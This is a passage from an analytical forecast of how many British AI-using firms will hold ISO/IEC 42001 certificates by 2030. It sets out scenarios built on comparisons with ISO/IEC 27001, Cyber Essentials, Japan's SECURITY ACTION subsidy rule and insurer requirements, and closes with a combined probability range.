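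Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Early Adoption of ISO 42001 Matters* (2025) cites a survey of more than 1,000 compliance professionals, in which 76% of organisations planned to pursue AI compliance soon with a framework like ISO/IEC 42001. That share of medium and large British deployers alone would be about 14,000 firms, many times the likely number of certificates worldwide. The survey is weak evidence of how many deployers will be certified, because planning to use a framework is much easier than passing an audit, and organisations with compliance staff are not typical deployers.

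Podrecca and Sartor's forecast for ISO/IEC 27001 shows that a technical method can also produce doubtful numbers. They applied grey models, which are designed for short and noisy series, to data from 2010 to 2020. Their best model matched past British figures to within 4% on average. It then predicted 29,465 British certificates in 2030, five times the 2020 count, and 412,338 in China, 33 times the 2020 count. The model sets no upper limit on the number of certificates, and Podrecca and Sartor note that it cannot account for new incentives, changes to the standard or the state of the economy. These factors are the most likely to affect uptake of an AI standard.

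### Setting k

ISO/IEC 27001 is the better reference for a certificate forecast, despite its lack of data by size. It had 1,701 certificates in Britain at the end of 2012, seven years after publication. If 60% of British firms use AI by the end of 2030, the formula gives 1,701 × 0.6, or about 1,020 certified deployers, before any adjustment for AI. (A straight line through ONS's figures for firms with 10 or more employees would reach 73%, so 60% allows for some slowing and for lower use among micro firms.)

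The head start for firms with ISO/IEC 27001 raises k, while vague controls, rival standards and certified suppliers lower it. Reasoning about these factors isn't enough to determine k precisely, but the early counts give some idea of its value.

ISO/IEC 27001 had 9,246 certificates worldwide after three years. ISO/IEC 42001 probably had between 500 and 1,000 in early 2026, just over two years after it was published. The number of organisations certified under Japan's information-security scheme doubled between its second and third years, from 423 to 852. If the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates also doubles, it will reach 1,000 to 2,000 after three years, and k will be between 0.11 and 0.22.

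A value of 0.25 seems reasonable, given that ISO/IEC 27001 started with certificate holders from an earlier standard and that accredited AI audits began late. This value gives a forecast of about 255 certified deployers.

A second calculation starts from an estimate of Britain's certificates in early 2026. No country except China has more than 7% of the world's ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. If Britain had 7% of the AI certificates in early 2026, it had 35 to 70. The number of certificates in Japan's scheme multiplied by between six and seven from its second year to its seventh, if the seventh-year count is estimated by drawing a straight line between the counts for years four and ten. The same growth would give Britain roughly 230 to 460 certificates at the end of 2030. The two calculations share some evidence, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring, but 300 is a fair central figure.

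### Three scenarios

The scenarios below are all set in Britain on 31 December 2030, when 60% of firms, or about 850,000, would be using AI. In the second and third, new rules would take effect in autumn 2028, about 27 months before that date.

| Scenario | What it counts | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new outside requirement | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | 50 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Public contracts require a certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | 130 | 1,100 | 9,300 |
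| A subsidy requires a self-declaration | Declarations | 4,200 | 42,000 | 71,000 |

The scenario with **no new outside requirement** includes demands that already exist, such as Microsoft's for some AI suppliers. Its range applies a factor of six, the typical error in the cross-standard comparisons, to the central figure of 300. This may be too cautious, since k has already removed some of the error.

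Most of the 300 firms would sell AI or advice about it. In the earlier sample of 23 certificate holders, two mainly used AI in their own work, and the same share of 300 would be about 26 firms. A small business told DSIT's interviewers that it would want the AI equivalent of an accountant's qualification before it gave an AI security product access to its spreadsheets. The product's supplier, rather than the small business, would obtain that credential.

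If half of the certificates went to micro and small firms, about one in 5,500 AI users of that size would hold one. The accountancy practice very likely would not hold one.

Large private buyers could raise the number of certificates without any government rule. DSIT found that 41% of large businesses, or about 3,400 companies, require their suppliers to hold some standard or accreditation, up from 21% a year earlier. If one in 20 of these companies also required ISO/IEC 42001, and each led five suppliers to get certified that otherwise wouldn't have, there would be about 850 more certificates. Nothing suggests that they plan to do this, but they already have the contracts and procedures to require it.

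**Public contracts require a certificate.** Britain's Cyber Essentials rule indicates how many firms such a requirement would likely reach. Between 5,300 and 15,700 certificate holders got certified for a government contract, depending on whether the estimate uses current applications or firms' first certificates. The midpoint is 10,500, and counting 60% of those holders as AI users gives 6,300 suppliers.

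The 6,300 suppliers would not all certify at once. In January 2017, 27 months after Britain's rule began, certification bodies were issuing Cyber Essentials certificates at no more than 13% of the current yearly rate. Applying that percentage to the suppliers adds about 820 certificates to the 300 that would exist anyway.

In the low case, 2.6% of the smaller number of suppliers certify, which is the share of contractors that had obtained a CMMC certificate when the US government suspended its deadline. In the high case, 80% of the larger number certify, which would require a firm deadline that the government kept. A cheaper certificate than ISO/IEC 42001 would make the high case more likely.

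A rule this demanding has perhaps a 10% chance of taking effect by autumn 2028. So far, British buyers have mostly asked about AI without requiring a standard, and the American requirements for contractors did not last.

**A subsidy requires a self-declaration.** Firms in Japan must make a free self-declaration, called SECURITY ACTION, to get an IT subsidy. By July 2020, 27 months after this rule began, there were 100,000 declarations, equal to 3.0% of the country's smaller firms. The same share of Britain's micro, small and medium firms would be about 42,000, or 5% of all AI users.

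This central figure assumes a British subsidy as large, relative to the number of firms, as Japan's. Britain currently has no comparable subsidy. The forecast depends far more on the size of the subsidy than on anything about AI. A scheme a tenth of that size would bring in about 4,200 declarations, while one that grew as fast as Japan's did in its best period would bring in about 71,000.

In this scenario, the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would probably stay near 300. Declarations would outnumber certificates by more than 100 to one, but many of the declarations would probably change little, as in Japan.

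### Why insurance has a smaller weight

The forecast has no insurance scenario because insurers have caused so little certification in the past. Their requirements led to 1.9% of Cyber Essentials certificates, and the same share of the 300 ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would be about six.

Some organisations feel more pressure than that figure suggests. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without at least Cyber Essentials. Another was considering the Plus level because insurers were asking for it more often. But only 10% of businesses have a dedicated cyber policy, and 37% have cyber cover as part of a wider one. Insurers have no influence over the 39% of businesses without cover that said they were not aware cyber insurance existed.

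Professional indemnity insurance could reach more deployers, especially in professions where firms cannot practise without it. Suppose the insurers of one in ten British firms that use AI refused to renew cover without an AI certificate, and 5% of those firms got certified while the rest switched insurers. That would add about 4,250 certificates, far more than the central case for public contracts. This has perhaps a 3% chance of happening by 2030, but it is one of the few ways small deployers could certify in large numbers.

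Insurance would deserve more weight if an insurer required ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 for cover, or removed an AI exclusion only for certified firms. Published claims data comparing similar firms with and without a certificate would also matter. A rise in the 1.9% figure for Cyber Essentials would be an early sign that insurers had become more willing to require certificates in general.

### The combined range

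There is roughly an 80% chance that between 50 and 2,000 British deployers will hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the end of 2030, allowing for a small chance of a public requirement or a change by insurers. The chance that more than 1% of deployers (about 8,500 firms) will hold one is perhaps one in 50. These probabilities are judgements informed by the comparisons above, not calculated from them.

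The range is wide, but it still makes some forecasts very unlikely. The earlier sample forecast, that at least 2% of small British firms that use AI would hold the certificate at the end of 2028, has well under a 1% chance of coming true. If half of small firms use AI by then, about 2,200 of them would have to be certified, which is more than the top of the range for firms of every size two years later.

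The effect of AI itself on certification is the hardest factor to allow for. By 2030, software may do much of an auditor's work or write a small firm's entire management system, which could make certification so cheap that earlier adoption data would be a poor guide. A forecast for 2028 would reduce this problem but leave too little time for the effect of a new rule to appear.
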